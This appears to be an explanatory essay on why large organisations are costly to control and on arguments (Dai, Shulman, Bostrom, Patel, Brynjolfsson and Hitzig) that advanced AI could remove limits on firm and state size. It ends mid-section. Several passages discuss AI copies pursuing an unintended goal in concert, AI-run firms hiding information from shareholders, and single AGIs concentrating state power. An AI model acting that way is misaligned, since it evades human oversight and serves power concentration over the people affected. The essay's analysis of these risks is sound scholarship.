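# How advanced AI could change the cost of controlling large organisations, and who would gain power from it

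## Why large organisations are costly to control

The leader of a large organisation, such as a general, a minister or the head of a supermarket chain, settles on a plan, but thousands of people the leader cannot see then decide, hour by hour, what happens. *Control costs* are the costs of getting an organisation to do what its leader wants, and economists have long suspected that they explain why organisations stop growing. Some economists and AI researchers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would cut control costs so far that firms and states could grow much larger with very few people running them. Others expect AI to help small organisations and markets just as much, or expect human judgement and law to continue to limit such growth.

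For about a century, economists have asked why one big firm does not end up producing everything if big firms produce more cheaply than small ones. The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), explained why anybody directs a firm at all. Because nobody knows the future, deciding what to make becomes the hard part of production, and a few confident people take on the job, promising everyone else a fixed wage in exchange for the right to give orders. In a preface to the 1933 reissue, Knight argued that the prospect of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to expand without end, so some equally strong force must make firms less efficient as they grow, or competition could not survive.

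While cotton, coal and steel slumped in Britain in the 1920s, a movement for "rationalisation" pressed for mergers, arguing that bigger firms had lower costs. *Theories of the firm in England before Coase* (Cristiano, 2015) traces how a handful of economists responded. Austin Robinson, at Cambridge, saw no upper limit to technical efficiency but held that management limits how large an efficient firm can be. Philip Sargant Florence, at Birmingham, thought of the manager of a big firm as an organisation, not a person, and saw no reason why an organisation should run out of capacity. The two debated this in the *Economic Journal* in 1934, to little effect. Arnold Plant, at the London School of Economics, granted that new methods could speed up contacts inside a firm, but doubted that they could do as much for the "(still only human) organism which endeavours to direct the business from the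 centre". Much of the present argument about AI is about whether the direction of a firm must remain only human.

### Firms and markets

Plant's student Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist at all, given that prices already direct people and materials to where buyers want them. He answered that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now use the term *transaction costs* for the costs of finding an outside supplier, bargaining with it and holding it to account. An employer replaces these separate contracts with a single one, under which a worker agrees to obey directions within stated limits in return for pay. The details are left for later, which suits an employer who does not yet know what next month's work will be.

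Coase gave several reasons why firms do not replace markets entirely. Organising one more transaction inside the firm may cost more than organising the last one. The person in charge may start to make mistakes, and use people and machines where they are worth less than they would be elsewhere. Labour may also cost a large firm more, because some people would rather run a small business than a department. A firm grows until arranging one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. Costs per unit that rise as an organisation grows are called *diseconomies of scale*. Coase expected them to set in sooner where a firm's activities are far apart, differ greatly from one another, or involve prices that change often.

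Coase wrote in the paper that inventions such as the telephone make it cheaper to organise at a distance and so tend to make firms larger. He added in a footnote that most inventions also make the market cheaper to use, and that firms will shrink if the telephone lowers that cost by more than it lowers the cost of organising. Coase's theory does not predict which will happen. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) raises the same question about AI.

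It is also less obvious than it looks that organising should get harder with size. The American economist Oliver Williamson imagined a company that bought a rival, left it to run exactly as before, and intervened only where doing so clearly improved results. The merged firm should never do worse than the two separate ones, and after enough mergers there would be one firm. *The Theory of the Firm* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1987) concludes that, since firms do have limits, such selective intervention cannot always be feasible, and that the theorist's job is to find out why.

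### The agency problem and the three control costs

Large organisations are costly to control partly because of the people who do the work. In any delegation, a *principal* gives a task to a *subordinate*. (Economists say "agent", which could be confused with AI agents.) The subordinate has other aims and knows things the principal does not, and the resulting losses are called the *agency problem*.

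An example that the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made famous in 1972 shows the basic difficulty. Two partners produce something together and split the proceeds equally, but nobody can tell who contributed what. An extra hour that adds £20 to the joint product earns the partner who works it only £10, so both work less than they would jointly like. No other split solves this, because giving each of them the full £20 would mean paying out £40. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who measures what each partner does, pays them accordingly and keeps whatever is left over, and so has a reason to monitor well. Holmstrom and Tirole object that this does not look much like a big company, where supervisors rarely own the profits and owners hardly watch the management. Somebody therefore has to watch the supervisors too, which adds further layers to the hierarchy. How fast the hierarchy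 grows depends on the *span of control*, the number of subordinates one manager directly supervises.

The costs of control come from monitoring, coordination and enforcement. *Monitoring* is finding out what the people or machines under one's authority are doing. A parcel company does this through depot supervisors, audits and drivers' handheld scanners. *Coordination* is making many separate decisions fit together, so that vans, sorting staff and parcels arrive at the same depot on the same night. *Enforcement* is getting instructions followed, through reward, dismissal, punishment or force. A company mostly relies on pay and dismissal, while a state can also use force if its soldiers and officials cooperate.

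The parts are worth separating because they behave differently. If every driver were honest and devoted, the parcel company could drop most of its monitoring and enforcement. It would still have to plan the routes, and it would still lack *local knowledge*, which is what only the person on the spot knows. Friedrich Hayek based much of his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge. Monitoring and enforcement can also substitute for each other. A company that seldom checks its drivers can compensate by paying wages they would hate to lose.

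### How intentions get lost on the way down

Williamson's "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967) models how large organisations lose control even when their members are willing to cooperate. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes the model at length. Williamson started from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story along a chain. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the people in the chain were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one chain, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat.

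Messages get garbled as they pass through the layers of a hierarchy, both reports going up and orders going down. The leader's attention is also limited, so learning about a new division means knowing less about the others. Williamson called the combined result *control loss*, the share of a leader's intention that is lost at each layer.

In the model, the surviving share is α, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, a subordinate's work serves nine-tenths of what the superior intended. Each manager directly supervises s people (the span of control). The organisation has n levels, counting the leader at the top and the production workers at the bottom, so there are s^(n−1) production workers and an order is passed down n−1 times to reach them. Williamson assumed that losses compound and that nobody lower down repairs them, so the share of the leader's intention that reaches the workers is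 α^(n−1).

The number of layers an order must cross is the logarithm of the workforce divided by the logarithm of the span, which is the number of people each manager supervises. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) uses the same formula to count layers. In an organisation with 1,000,000 production workers, an order must cross six layers at a span of 10 and three at a span of 100.

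| Span of control | Layers | Managers, including the leader | Intention that arrives, at 90% per layer | Intention that arrives, at 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 111,111 | 53% | 94% |
| 100 | 3 | 10,101 | 73% | 97% |

Better transmission and a flatter hierarchy both help, but better transmission helps more. The table also leaves out a drawback of the wider span: a manager with 100 subordinates has a tenth as much time for each as a manager with 10. Williamson considered a version of the model in which α depends on the span. If going from 10 subordinates to 100 cut the surviving share from 90 percent to 81 percent per layer, the three-layer organisation would deliver the same 53 percent as the six-layer one.

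To get from control loss to a best size, Williamson added money. Suppose each worker would make one unit of output if the leader's intention arrived whole. Actual output is then (αs)^(n−1). Each unit sells for P and uses up r in materials, workers earn w, and each level of management earns β times the level below it. Net revenue comes to

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w·s^n/(s − β).

Each extra level multiplies output by αs and the wage bill by s. The only limit on size in the model is that the wage bill grows faster than output, because α is below 1, and exceeds revenue past some number of levels.

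The limit on an organisation's size is very sensitive to α. Suppose each manager supervises 10 people, each level earns 50% more than the one below, and a worker's undistorted output, net of materials, is worth twice the wage. With α at 0.90, net revenue peaks between five and six levels, at about 39,000 workers. With α at 0.95, it peaks near eleven levels and about 8 billion workers, roughly the world's population. No real firm would grow that large, because its output would drive down the selling price, which the model holds fixed. But this sensitivity explains why people who think AI could push α close to 1 talk about organisations with no natural size limit.

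The assumption that losses compound is the most open to question. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller suggested in 1980 that effective monitoring might correct errors along the way, and concluded that organisations could grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true of a message passed only from person to person, but leaders also make surprise visits, commission audits, write to all staff at once and read the sales figures. These ways around the chain of command cost money, so they are control costs too, and their price determines how far losses compound. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also argue that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable. In their simulation, control collapsed in eight out of ten runs within 100 rounds of decisions. But an earlier version showed no collapse, which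 appeared only after they assumed that poor questions from a boss draw disproportionately poor answers. The simulation illustrates how control might unravel but provides little evidence that it does.

Williamson's loss arises among people who mean well. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) considered workers who would rather shirk, and found that the height of the hierarchy may limit the size of the firm if workers can tell when someone is watching, but not if they can't. Holmstrom and Tirole give a simplified version of the case where workers can't tell. A worker values avoiding effort at an amount g. A supervisor with s subordinates checks on each of them with probability 1/s, and anyone caught shirking loses the wage. Working is then worthwhile only if the wage is at least g times s, so a supervisor with twice as many subordinates must pay each of them twice as much. At that wage everybody does the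 whole job, and no work is lost between layers. If a worker's output is worth more than four times g, adding a layer raises profit, and so does adding the next, so the best firm is either one self-employed person or infinitely large. Holmstrom and Tirole find this unsatisfactory and stress how much it depends on the way supervision works. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the theory outright, citing Camacho and White's 1981 refutation of its mathematics. The theory's basic trade-off still holds, in that whatever raises the chance of a check lowers the wage needed to keep people working.

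Diseconomies of scale are hard to see in company accounts. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2002) tested a later list of Williamson's on the 784 largest manufacturers in the United States. The list includes distorted communication, the weak incentives of an employment contract, managers who lose touch with the outside, and the sour atmosphere that narrow jobs create. These problems increased with size and held back growth and profits, but economies of scale offset much of the damage, so size had no strong direct relation to performance. The data are a single cross-section, which cannot establish that size caused the problems. Still, they suggest that the costs and savings of scale nearly balance at the limit of firm size. If so, a moderate fall in control costs could raise that limit considerably.

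### Size, efficiency and power

A larger organisation is not necessarily more powerful. Size is how much activity one leader directs; Coase measured it by the number of transactions a firm organises for itself. Efficiency is how much an organisation produces from its inputs. Power is the ability to take decisions that other people must live with and cannot easily escape or reverse. A supermarket chain with several hundred thousand staff may have very little power, because it loses customers to nearby shops when it raises prices and staff to nearby employers when it pays too little. By contrast, the twelve voting members of a US Federal Reserve committee set interest rate policy for the world's largest economy.

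Organisations also grow for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. One, which Knight identified, is monopoly profit. Holmstrom and Tirole suggest that managers may also want a large staff because it impresses future employers, makes their department harder to close, takes some pressure off them and creates promotions they can offer. The British rationalisers said they wanted mergers for the savings and not for the monopoly, but according to Cristiano, Plant did not believe that the two would stay separate.

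The political worry about AI is *power concentration*, in which a small group makes most of the important decisions without effective checks. Cheaper control could cause this without any organisation growing, if a leader came to need only fifty willing people for what used to take fifty thousand. Headcount would then be a poor guide to an organisation's size, since a company of ten people directing a million AI agents would be enormous by Coase's measure.

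### AI agents in a hierarchy

*Advanced AI*, in this debate, means AI agents capable enough to do much of the work of managers and staff. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe such agents as able to plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. Because agents are software, a firm with one good AI auditor can run as many copies in parallel as its computers allow, whereas a second human auditor takes as long to train as the first. Agents also work faster than people, and can read in minutes a stack of reports that would take a supervisor all morning.

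An AI agent can assist a manager by taking over routine checking and scheduling, so that the manager can supervise more people. In Farach's model of this case, the span of control is one divided by the share of the manager's time that each subordinate takes. If each takes 10 percent, the manager can supervise ten people. AI reduces the routine part of that 10 percent, but some decisions may still need the manager in person. For example, AI tools can draft a newspaper's routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. If such decisions take 2 percent of the manager's time per subordinate, the span can never exceed 50, however little time the rest takes, and an organisation of a million workers still needs four layers of managers. Farach assumes this minimum rather than measuring it. If it were zero, the span could grow without limit as AI reduced the routine work.

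An AI agent can also be a subordinate, and the agency problem may then apply to it too. Hadfield and Koh compare the goal that developers set in training to an incomplete contract. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so an agent may very competently pursue something they did not intend. An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants. A leader whose agents were all intent-aligned would not need to deter shirking or pay a wage premium, but would still have the cost of coordinating them.

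## The argument that loyal AI copies remove the limit on size

Several writers have argued that a company could grow far beyond the size at which companies stop growing today if its head replaced the whole staff with copies of a single AI system, each trying to do what the head wanted. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the most compact version of this argument in 2019, writing about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work that a person can.

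The argument starts from the advantages of size. A bigger firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales, and some products, such as a messaging service, become more useful as more people join. Dai added the gain from merging monopolies. Suppose one company makes all the steel and another makes all the cars. The steel for a car costs £2,000 to make, and the carmaker has no other costs. Nobody will pay £10,000 for a car, but each £1,000 off that price brings in 1,000 buyers a year. As separate companies, the steelmaker does best by charging £6,000 for the steel in each car, and the carmaker by charging £8,000 for the car. They sell 2,000 cars and earn £12 million between them. A merged company would supply itself with steel at cost and charge £6,000 for the car. It would sell 4,000 cars and earn £16 million, and buyers would be better off too.

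Dai argued that companies do not keep merging because the costs of coordinating people grow faster than the number of people, and that most of these costs arise because people have different aims. For example, a plant manager who could make 1,200 cars a week may tell head office that the limit is 1,000, because the manager's bonus depends on beating the target. Head office suspects this and sends auditors, and the manager then spends time trying to look good to them. Copies of one AI with a shared aim could ask each other what they know and believe the answer. This would remove the main cost that limits the size of companies, while keeping the savings of scale. On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

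Dai's "coordination costs" include what it costs to monitor people and enforce instructions, and these are the parts that a shared aim would remove. How far a company would then grow depends on how much cost is left. As a rough illustration, take a firm with fixed costs F of £50 million a year, in which every pair of workers causes friction costing k, or £1 a year. With n workers, the cost per worker, apart from wages, is

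F/n + k(n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when n is about √(2F/k), or 10,000 workers. If differing aims cause three-quarters of the friction and AI removes that part, the best size only doubles, to 20,000. If they cause 99 percent of it, the best size is 100,000. The limit disappears only if nothing is left. Real firms avoid most of these pairwise dealings by having a hierarchy, so the numbers mean little in themselves, but they show why the critics concentrated on the costs that loyalty would not remove.

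### Where the loyalty would come from

Dai took the shared aim for granted. Nine years earlier, Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had proposed a way to produce one. The paper concerns *emulations*, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An employer would save the state of an emulation and test it at length with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Every copy would start with the motives the original had when it passed the tests. Experience would gradually make the copies differ, so each would work only briefly before the employer deleted it and started a fresh copy from the same file. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), a talk in Oxford, Shulman applied the idea to intelligent programs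 in general.

Copying a selfish manager does not produce a shared aim, because each copy wants the bonus for itself. Shulman therefore looked at what would favour a *superorganism*, a group of emulations who would each accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. Such a group could produce more. An employer could save a worker at the most alert moment of the day and start a copy from that moment for every short job, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold. If emulations could copy themselves freely, they would bid up the price of computers until their wages only just covered their running costs. Even a modest advantage would then let one group outbid the others for computers.

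Shulman thought that a government could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of the same saved file, perhaps one for every other resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point about AI projects. Projects run by people suffer from agency problems as they grow, including staff who give away secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a system with "perfectly loyal parts" could avoid some of the usual diseconomies of scale. It could also keep a plan secret for a long time, since rivals would find no disgruntled employee to hire or bribe. Bostrom also argued that a single AI agent would not face a risk that discourages groups of people from seizing power. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from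 the other forty, nothing stops thirty-five of the sixty from doing the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each of the hundred has a reason to leave the rules alone.

Dai and Bostrom describe different kinds of loyalty. The staff of Dai's company are loyal to a person, whereas the parts of Bostrom's system are loyal to the system, whatever its goal is. A million copies of an AI with the wrong goal might cooperate smoothly in pursuing it. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers cannot be sure what goal their training has produced. Smooth cooperation between copies would therefore not show that they are loyal to the person in charge.

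### What copying, merging and speed add

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a company managed and staffed entirely by AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Patel developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and hundreds of products. Patel imagines an "AI Sundar" whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies plan every product, check every software change, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, all guided by the same view of the company's purpose.

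Copying relieves shortages of the leader's attention and of talent. With copies, the leader's attention is limited by how many computers the company can pay for. In Williamson's model of control loss, managers who understand orders just as the leader meant them bring the share of the leader's intent that survives each layer of management close to 1. A company could also train one outstanding engineer at great expense and spread the cost over thousands of copies, or copy a whole team that had worked well together.

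Patel also thinks that whole companies could reproduce. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best-run company does not clone itself and take over every industry, and answers that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. A company staffed by AIs could set up a new division with the same habits and know-how as the old one. This would remove an obstacle to growth that has little to do with loyalty, because today even a company with devoted staff has to recruit and train people for each new business.

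Identical copies soon have different information, because one is running a data centre while another is talking to a supplier. Patel's answer is *merging*, in which a central AI, "mega-Sundar", sends out smaller specialised versions of itself and takes back what they learn. They might write summaries for it, or pass on the numerical patterns in which a neural network holds information. Engineers might also build the lessons into the central model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A human chief executive gets filtered reports, but Patel expects almost no miscommunication between the centre and its copies. Bostrom had suggested something similar, with a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He added that the copies would need to store their knowledge in a common format, which the first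 brain emulations would not have.

Merging is the most speculative of these advantages, and more communication may not always be better. Patel suggests in a footnote that AIs may do better if they have to squeeze their messages into a limited set of symbols, because this forces them to work out what matters. Such messages leave things out, as a manager's report does. Having a central AI read everything would also be expensive. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, or $500,000 for each current employee. The company would still have large coordination costs, but it would pay them to suppliers of chips and electricity.

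Speed is the remaining advantage. Bostrom compares a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Decisions would not speed up by that much, because a processor needs a great many cycles to do anything like thinking. Patel imagines the central AI considering whether to buy eBay, simulating how the competition authorities would respond, and then using its last five minutes of computing time to compare 1,000 other strategies. If head office could revise its plans this quickly, a large firm might cope better in markets with frequent price changes, where Coase expected firms to reach their limits sooner. But the competition authorities would still take months to answer, and the simulation might predict their answer wrongly.

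### Coordination among the loyal

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that shared values help coordination as much as Shulman supposed. Loyalty is strong in small units, such as a body or a team, and much weaker in a species or a nation. Parts of a large system that adapt to different surroundings may come to value different things, and finding and correcting this drift costs money. Resetting every copy to the same saved file would prevent drift but also erase what the copies had learned. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman had in mind, and that society would need them in any case. Copied workers might make organisations somewhat larger, but Hanson saw no reason to expect them to span a civilisation.

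Hanson's objection shows that Shulman's method conflicts with Patel's. Shulman keeps copies loyal by deleting them before experience changes them, while Patel's company grows strong by keeping what its copies have learned. A company that wanted both would have to absorb its copies' lessons without absorbing any change in their aims. Dai thought that copies of an AGI could specialise and probably still keep the same aims. This is harder with emulations, because an employer who picks the best person to emulate for each job ends up with staff who want different things. The case for an organisation of unlimited size depends on AI being different, but Dai offered no evidence that it would be.

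The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Dai's argument for a newsletter and found it compelling, provided that people could build intent-aligned AGI. But Shah doubted that differing aims were the main problem in large companies. In those where Shah had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand. Explaining such a plan to everybody takes a lot of work even if everybody is loyal.

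Dai replied that a large company need not explain its whole plan to everybody, and borrowed a comparison from Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* between two ways to organise a dozen businesses. They can be separate companies, each with its own chief executive, board and investors, or they can be divisions of one company. The divisions keep the same accounts and manager incentives they would have as separate companies, and each has a special class of shares so that investors can follow it. The chief executive at the top intervenes only selectively, as in Williamson's puzzle about mergers. Hanson asked why big companies don't work like this.

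Hanson's favoured answer was that chief executives won't leave their divisions alone, because one who seldom intervenes has less to do and might deserve less pay than the division managers. A loyal AI at the top would have no such motive to meddle, which supports Dai's argument. The economist Arnold Kling had suggested to Hanson that a decentralised company cannot control the risks its units take, citing the insurer AIG. Loyal division managers would not hide their risks, but they could still misjudge them.

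Shah pointed out that divisions of one company do not compete with outside firms and will survive or fail together, but guessed that the loss would be small. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so that head office could close any that lost more than it was worth to the rest. Shah accepted this but wondered what would happen if each division became a monopoly, leaving nobody to replace it. Shah ended up more convinced that agency problems are much larger than the other costs. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and had not answered when Dai asked what else matters.

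Dai's answer seems to work well for some gains from merging and poorly for others. A merged company has to intervene to do better than separate companies would, and some interventions need much less information than others. In the steel and car example, head office needs to know only the cost of the steel to set the right internal price. If the gain comes from redesigning forty products to work together, thousands of workers need to understand much of the plan, and Shah's objection applies in full.

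### Profit, loss and shareholders

Even Patel does not think that one company must end up running everything, because AI planners inside a company would work towards targets that can be wrong. Patel draws on Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which treats an economy as nested layers of optimisation. Planning inside a firm is fast but can drift away from what customers want. Profits and losses correct it slowly, by shrinking or closing firms that plan badly. Patel compares profits and losses to the "loss function" in machine learning, which measures how far off a system is during training.

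Loyalty does not help with this problem, since loyal staff will carry out a bad plan as faithfully as a good one. The check also weakens as a company takes over its rivals, because customers with no alternative will keep buying a poor product. Patel thinks better AI may shift the balance towards larger firms, and suggests that a firm could imitate the market by giving more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. This resembles Dai's divisions with separate accounts, and it has the same weakness if no outside firm is left for comparison.

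Patel also expects the agency problem to get worse between the shareholders and the AIs that run the company. The AI chief executive and its copies would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The secrecy Bostrom describes would make this harder to fix. Today a worried shareholder may learn something from an employee who resigns in protest or talks to a journalist, but a company staffed by loyal copies would have no such employees. Investors would presumably want stronger guarantees before investing, and the cost of providing them could limit the company's growth even if its internal control costs were close to zero.

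### One AI for a whole economy

Dai expected the argument to apply to states as well. Some governments would see that copies of one AI could run an economy more efficiently than competing firms. They would nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or a small, close-knit group. Countries that refused to do the same would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

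Shah agreed that the danger lay mainly with governments. Companies already face competition law, which Shah expected to last. Dai was less confident, because one argument against monopolies is that they are inefficient, and AI would weaken that argument. Shah was less worried about a government that controlled the economy if voters still controlled the government.

Shah's main objection was that inefficient countries usually survive, whereas inefficient companies go bankrupt. Without that kind of selection, governments would centralise only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, came across this argument, and trusted it enough to act. Shah made an exception for direct military competition, which would put real pressure on governments to centralise. Dai replied that a country can lose influence without disappearing, as its share of the world's resources and its bargaining power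 shrink. Leaders and voters also care about prestige, and authoritarian governments tend to centralise anyway.

This pressure is stronger when economies grow faster. If two economies of equal size grow at 2 and 3 percent a year, the faster one is about 63 percent larger after fifty years, so the slower country has plenty of time to respond. Shulman thought an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If one economy doubled every four weeks and the other every five, the faster one would be about six times as large after a year. Shulman expected that other nations might then drop their restrictions on copied workers, or that the leading power might disarm them. A state of self-sacrificing copies might also take greater risks in war, since it could lose 90 percent of its population and restore them from saved files once it had rebuilt the computers.

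Dai's example was the Soviet Union. Many people in Western countries supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as though it might outperform the West, and many intellectuals had favoured it earlier on theoretical grounds alone. Dai took this as a sign that countries copy a system that seems to be winning, but admitted that it is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

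## The argument that AI moves local knowledge to the centre

Even loyal subordinates know things that their leader does not. A café manager who wants only the chain to succeed may know that the school on the corner closes early on Wednesdays, while head office, which decides how much food to send, does not. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists debated whether a government could run a whole economy, and the main argument against central planning became that planners lacked this kind of local knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig now argue that AI weakens this objection, because it can carry local knowledge to the centre and help the centre use it.

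### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920. In a socialist economy the state owns the factories, machines and land, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no market prices. Mises argued that without these prices, planners would have no sensible way to compare methods of production. They could not tell, for example, whether to build a bridge from steel or concrete, because they would not know which material other people needed more.

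The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, and Abba Lerner developed the same approach. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), who side with Mises, describe the scheme in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. People would choose their own jobs and what to buy. The state would own the factories and give their managers two rules: charge what it costs to make one more unit, and make the quantity at which the average cost is lowest. The board would cut the price of tractors, for example, if they piled up in warehouses and raise it if they ran out. Lange thought this would be as efficient as a market economy while avoiding monopolies and slumps.

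Hayek objected that real competition would do the job better than a government imitating it. By 1940, in *Socialist Calculation*, he considered the older idea that a planning authority could calculate all the values itself to be settled. In his best-known reply, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no one mind ever has all the facts about an economy, though he granted that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one did. Experts may hold most of the scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Reports to the centre lose this detail because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The details also keep changing, and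 Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because of change.

Hayek concluded that planners must leave decisions that depend on local knowledge to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know how to fit his decisions in with everyone else's, and he can learn this from prices with little effort. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

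Lange later accepted a larger role for markets. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, he came to want the board to set prices only in industries with few firms, and in 1943 he advised Poland to leave farms and shops in private hands. But in an essay published in 1967, he wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. Hayek had never thought the arithmetic was the main difficulty, because somebody still has to find the numbers to put into the equations.

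*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. The score combined eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet essential needs, inequality and pollution, so lower is better. In test economies the planner averaged 0.11 and the better of the two markets averaged 0.27. But the planner, unlike the firms, could consult a table of what each industry needs from the others. Although the planner saw demand only imperfectly, it started with much of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner could not get. Also, in a typical simulated economy about 41 percent of the industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero points out both flaws and does not claim that planning would win in a real economy.

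### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn Hayek's argument into a model and ask what AI changes. Brynjolfsson is at Stanford University, and Hitzig was working at OpenAI when they presented the paper. Their slides state the underlying principle as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making", meaning that whoever makes a decision should have the knowledge it requires. An organisation can achieve this by giving the decision to whoever has the knowledge, as Hayek recommended, or by moving the knowledge to whoever makes the decision.

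The argument builds on a theory of ownership that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the cases a contract leaves open. Owners therefore bargain from a stronger position, and people who expect a good deal have more reason to put in effort beforehand.

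The model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café in a chain. They start by agreeing who will own the cafés. Then each invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they produce and bargain over the proceeds.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a standard formula for the bargaining, the *Shapley value*. It imagines the parties joining the business one at a time, gives each of them whatever their arrival adds, and averages over every possible order of arrival. A manager's reward for extra effort then has three parts:

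- a third of what the effort adds when all three parties work together
- a sixth of what it adds when the manager works with headquarters alone
- half of what it adds when the manager works without headquarters

The last share is so large because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager who joins after the other manager but before headquarters therefore counts as working alone.

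The model has two last numbers. The gain from joint direction, λ, is the value of a person's effort when both cafés run together divided by its value when only one is in use, and is at least 1. The manager's independence, α, is the share of that single-café value that the manager could achieve without headquarters, and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that learning the local tastes would add £12,000 a year to profits if the manager and headquarters ran that one café together, and that α is 0.5, so the manager could make £6,000 of this alone. With both cafés under joint direction the same effort adds £12,000 times λ. A manager who owns the café can expect a reward of

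£12,000 × (λ/3 + 1/6 + α/2).

If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager who leaves has no café to run, so the last part disappears. But headquarters can now use what the manager learned in both cafés, even if it has fallen out with the other manager. The sixth therefore applies to £12,000 times λ, and the reward is

£12,000 × (λ/3 + λ/6).

The second amount is larger when λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 2.5 in the example. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both cafés. So above that threshold, everybody invests more under central ownership and there is more to share. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1.

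The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 2, the managers invest less when headquarters owns the cafés, but headquarters invests more. Central ownership may still produce more overall if headquarters' investment, for example in a better supply chain, matters more than the managers'.

### When knowledge cannot move

So far the example has assumed that a café is worth the same whoever runs it. To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge as a separate asset and assume that a café is useless to anybody who lacks its local knowledge. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café whose manager has left. The effort of the manager who stays is then worth only £12,000 to headquarters and that manager together, however large λ is. The table gives the manager's reward for learning the local tastes, with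 α still at 0.5.

| Gain from joint direction (λ) | Manager owns the café | Headquarters owns both, and knowledge can move | Headquarters owns both, and knowledge cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £9,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| 2.5 | £15,000 | £15,000 | £12,000 |
| 4 | £21,000 | £24,000 | £18,000 |

When knowledge cannot move, a manager who owns the café earns £3,000 more from the effort at every value of λ. Headquarters' reward does not depend on who owns the cafés, because it can never use a café without its manager. Total output is therefore higher when the managers own the cafés. This result, Proposition 2, holds even if joint direction would be enormously valuable.

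Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes local knowledge *codifiable*, meaning that a computer can store it and pass it on. They describe three ways this happens. AI makes written records easier to use, for example by reading old paper files. It learns skills that people have but cannot explain, from recordings of experts at work or from the sensors of driverless cars. And it finds patterns that no one knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments.

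Once headquarters can own the knowledge together with the café, Proposition 1 applies again. With λ at 4, the manager's reward under central ownership rises from £18,000 to £24,000, which is more than the £21,000 the manager would get as an owner. The only change to the cafés is that the knowledge can be transferred. But this change does not always favour headquarters. With λ at 2, the reward under central ownership rises from £10,000 to £12,000, which is still less than the £13,000 the manager would get as an owner.

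### How much headquarters can take in

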